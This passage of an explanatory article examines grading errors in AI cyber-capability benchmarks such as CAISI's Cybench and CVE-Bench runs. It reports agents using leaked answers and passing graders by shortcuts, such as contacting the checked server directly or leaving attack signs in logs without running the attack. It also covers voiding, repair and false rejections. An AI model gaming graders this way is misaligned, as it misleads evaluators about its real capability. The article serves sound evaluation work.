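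But voiding runs that used leaked answers can inflate an agent's score. Agents may turn to leaked answers mainly on tasks they can't solve, in which case voiding removes the hardest tasks from the average. Suppose an agent solves 30 of 100 tasks honestly and uses leaked answers on ten others that it would otherwise have failed. Its true success rate is 30%, but voiding those ten runs raises the reported rate to 33%. Voiding also leaves different agents with scores on different sets of tasks. Dropping the affected tasks for every agent would at least make the comparison fair.

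CAISI suggests discarding runs by hand when violations are rare, and adding a model judge that automatically marks them as failures when they are common. Either approach is easier to defend when the evaluators have stated the rule in advance, which CAISI had not always done. It hadn't told agents in its Cybench prompt not to look up flags, or in its CVE-Bench prompt that they had to use the specified weakness. In the new CVE-Bench prompt, it tells agents that causing the same effect another way will end the task and count as a failure.

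Repairing the task and rerunning it gives the best answer but takes the most work. It is especially worthwhile when several agents have used the same flaw, because the next one probably will too. CVE-Bench's developers did this, and *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) describes two main repairs. In three tasks, the grader checked that a particular server was contacted but not that the application under attack had contacted it, so agents could pass by contacting the server themselves. In nine others, the grader looked for a sign of an attack that could appear in the logs even if the attack never ran.

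Success rates fell by up to 10% after the first repair and by up to 32.5% after the second. Removing false passes may not explain all of the second drop. The new grader requires agents to extract specific data from the target, which may be harder than the attack the old grader was meant to detect, so some agents that had passed legitimately may have failed the repaired version. Evaluators could check the old trajectories to see which passes were genuine.

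Repairing a task can also block a legitimate route. One application in CVE-Bench had several known weaknesses, and Zhu and colleagues restricted each task so that agents couldn't exploit all of them at once. This makes sense for a benchmark that measures whether agents can exploit a particular weakness, but it would remove routes that should count in a test of whether they can break into the application by any means.

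### Valid solves scored as failures

Zhu and colleagues say that a grader should report success if and only if the agent has completed the task. A grader violates this condition when it passes an agent that cheated or rejects a valid solve. Wrongly rejected solves may be harder to notice than false passes, because nobody has much reason to investigate a plausible failure.

Reviews intended to catch cheating can also cause this error. CAISI's model reviewers wrongly flagged valid CTF solutions as unintended, partly because designers hide flags in so many ways. The reviewers became much more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solutions. But a reviewer that has the intended solution may also treat every departure from it as cheating. CAISI made use of this tendency in early versions of the system by asking reviewers to flag any successful solution that differed from the intended one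 and having people sort through the results.

Rules can also be too strict. CAISI's old CVE-Bench prompt restricted agents to the files and information they had received, so an agent that obeyed it might have failed because it lacked the target's source code. Human researchers often download and study that code, and CAISI considered it reasonable for agents to do the same. The new prompt explicitly allows agents to download it.

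Graders may also crash. Bulanek (2026), in *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap*, reports that when CVE-Bench's grading program crashed, the benchmark recorded the run as an unsuccessful attack. Bulanek argues that this lowers the strongest agents' scores most, because a successful attack is more likely to leave the target in a state that crashes the grader. Bulanek also describes how to reproduce the fault without an AI model, using the benchmark's reference solution.

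Neither the benchmark's maintainers nor an independent tester appears to have confirmed the fault. Bulanek's company sells AI security testing, and its agent was in the affected runs. The agent reported serious weaknesses in those runs, but this doesn't prove that it achieved any effect that counts toward the benchmark score. Bulanek acknowledges that in other runs the grader correctly rejected attacks that found a weakness but missed the objective. It is therefore unclear how many successes, if any, the fault concealed.

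False passes and missed solves can cancel out in an average while still distorting comparisons. If *p* is the share of runs that truly succeed, *m* is the share of those successes that the grader misses, and *f* is the share of failures that it passes, then the recorded success rate is

$$p(1-m) + (1-p)f$$

Suppose the grader rejects 25% of successes and passes 5% of failures. An agent that truly succeeds in 20% of runs scores 19%, which is close to its true rate even though about a fifth of its recorded passes are false. A stronger agent that succeeds in 60% of runs scores only 47%, so the grader reduces the gap between the agents from 40 percentage points to 28. An evaluator who had checked the grader only against the weaker agent's overall success rate would have missed the problem.

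Evaluators can catch some of these errors by testing the grader on the reference solution, a valid alternative, and a known cheat. The grader should also report its own crashes separately from failed attacks, so that evaluators can inspect those runs before including them in the average.
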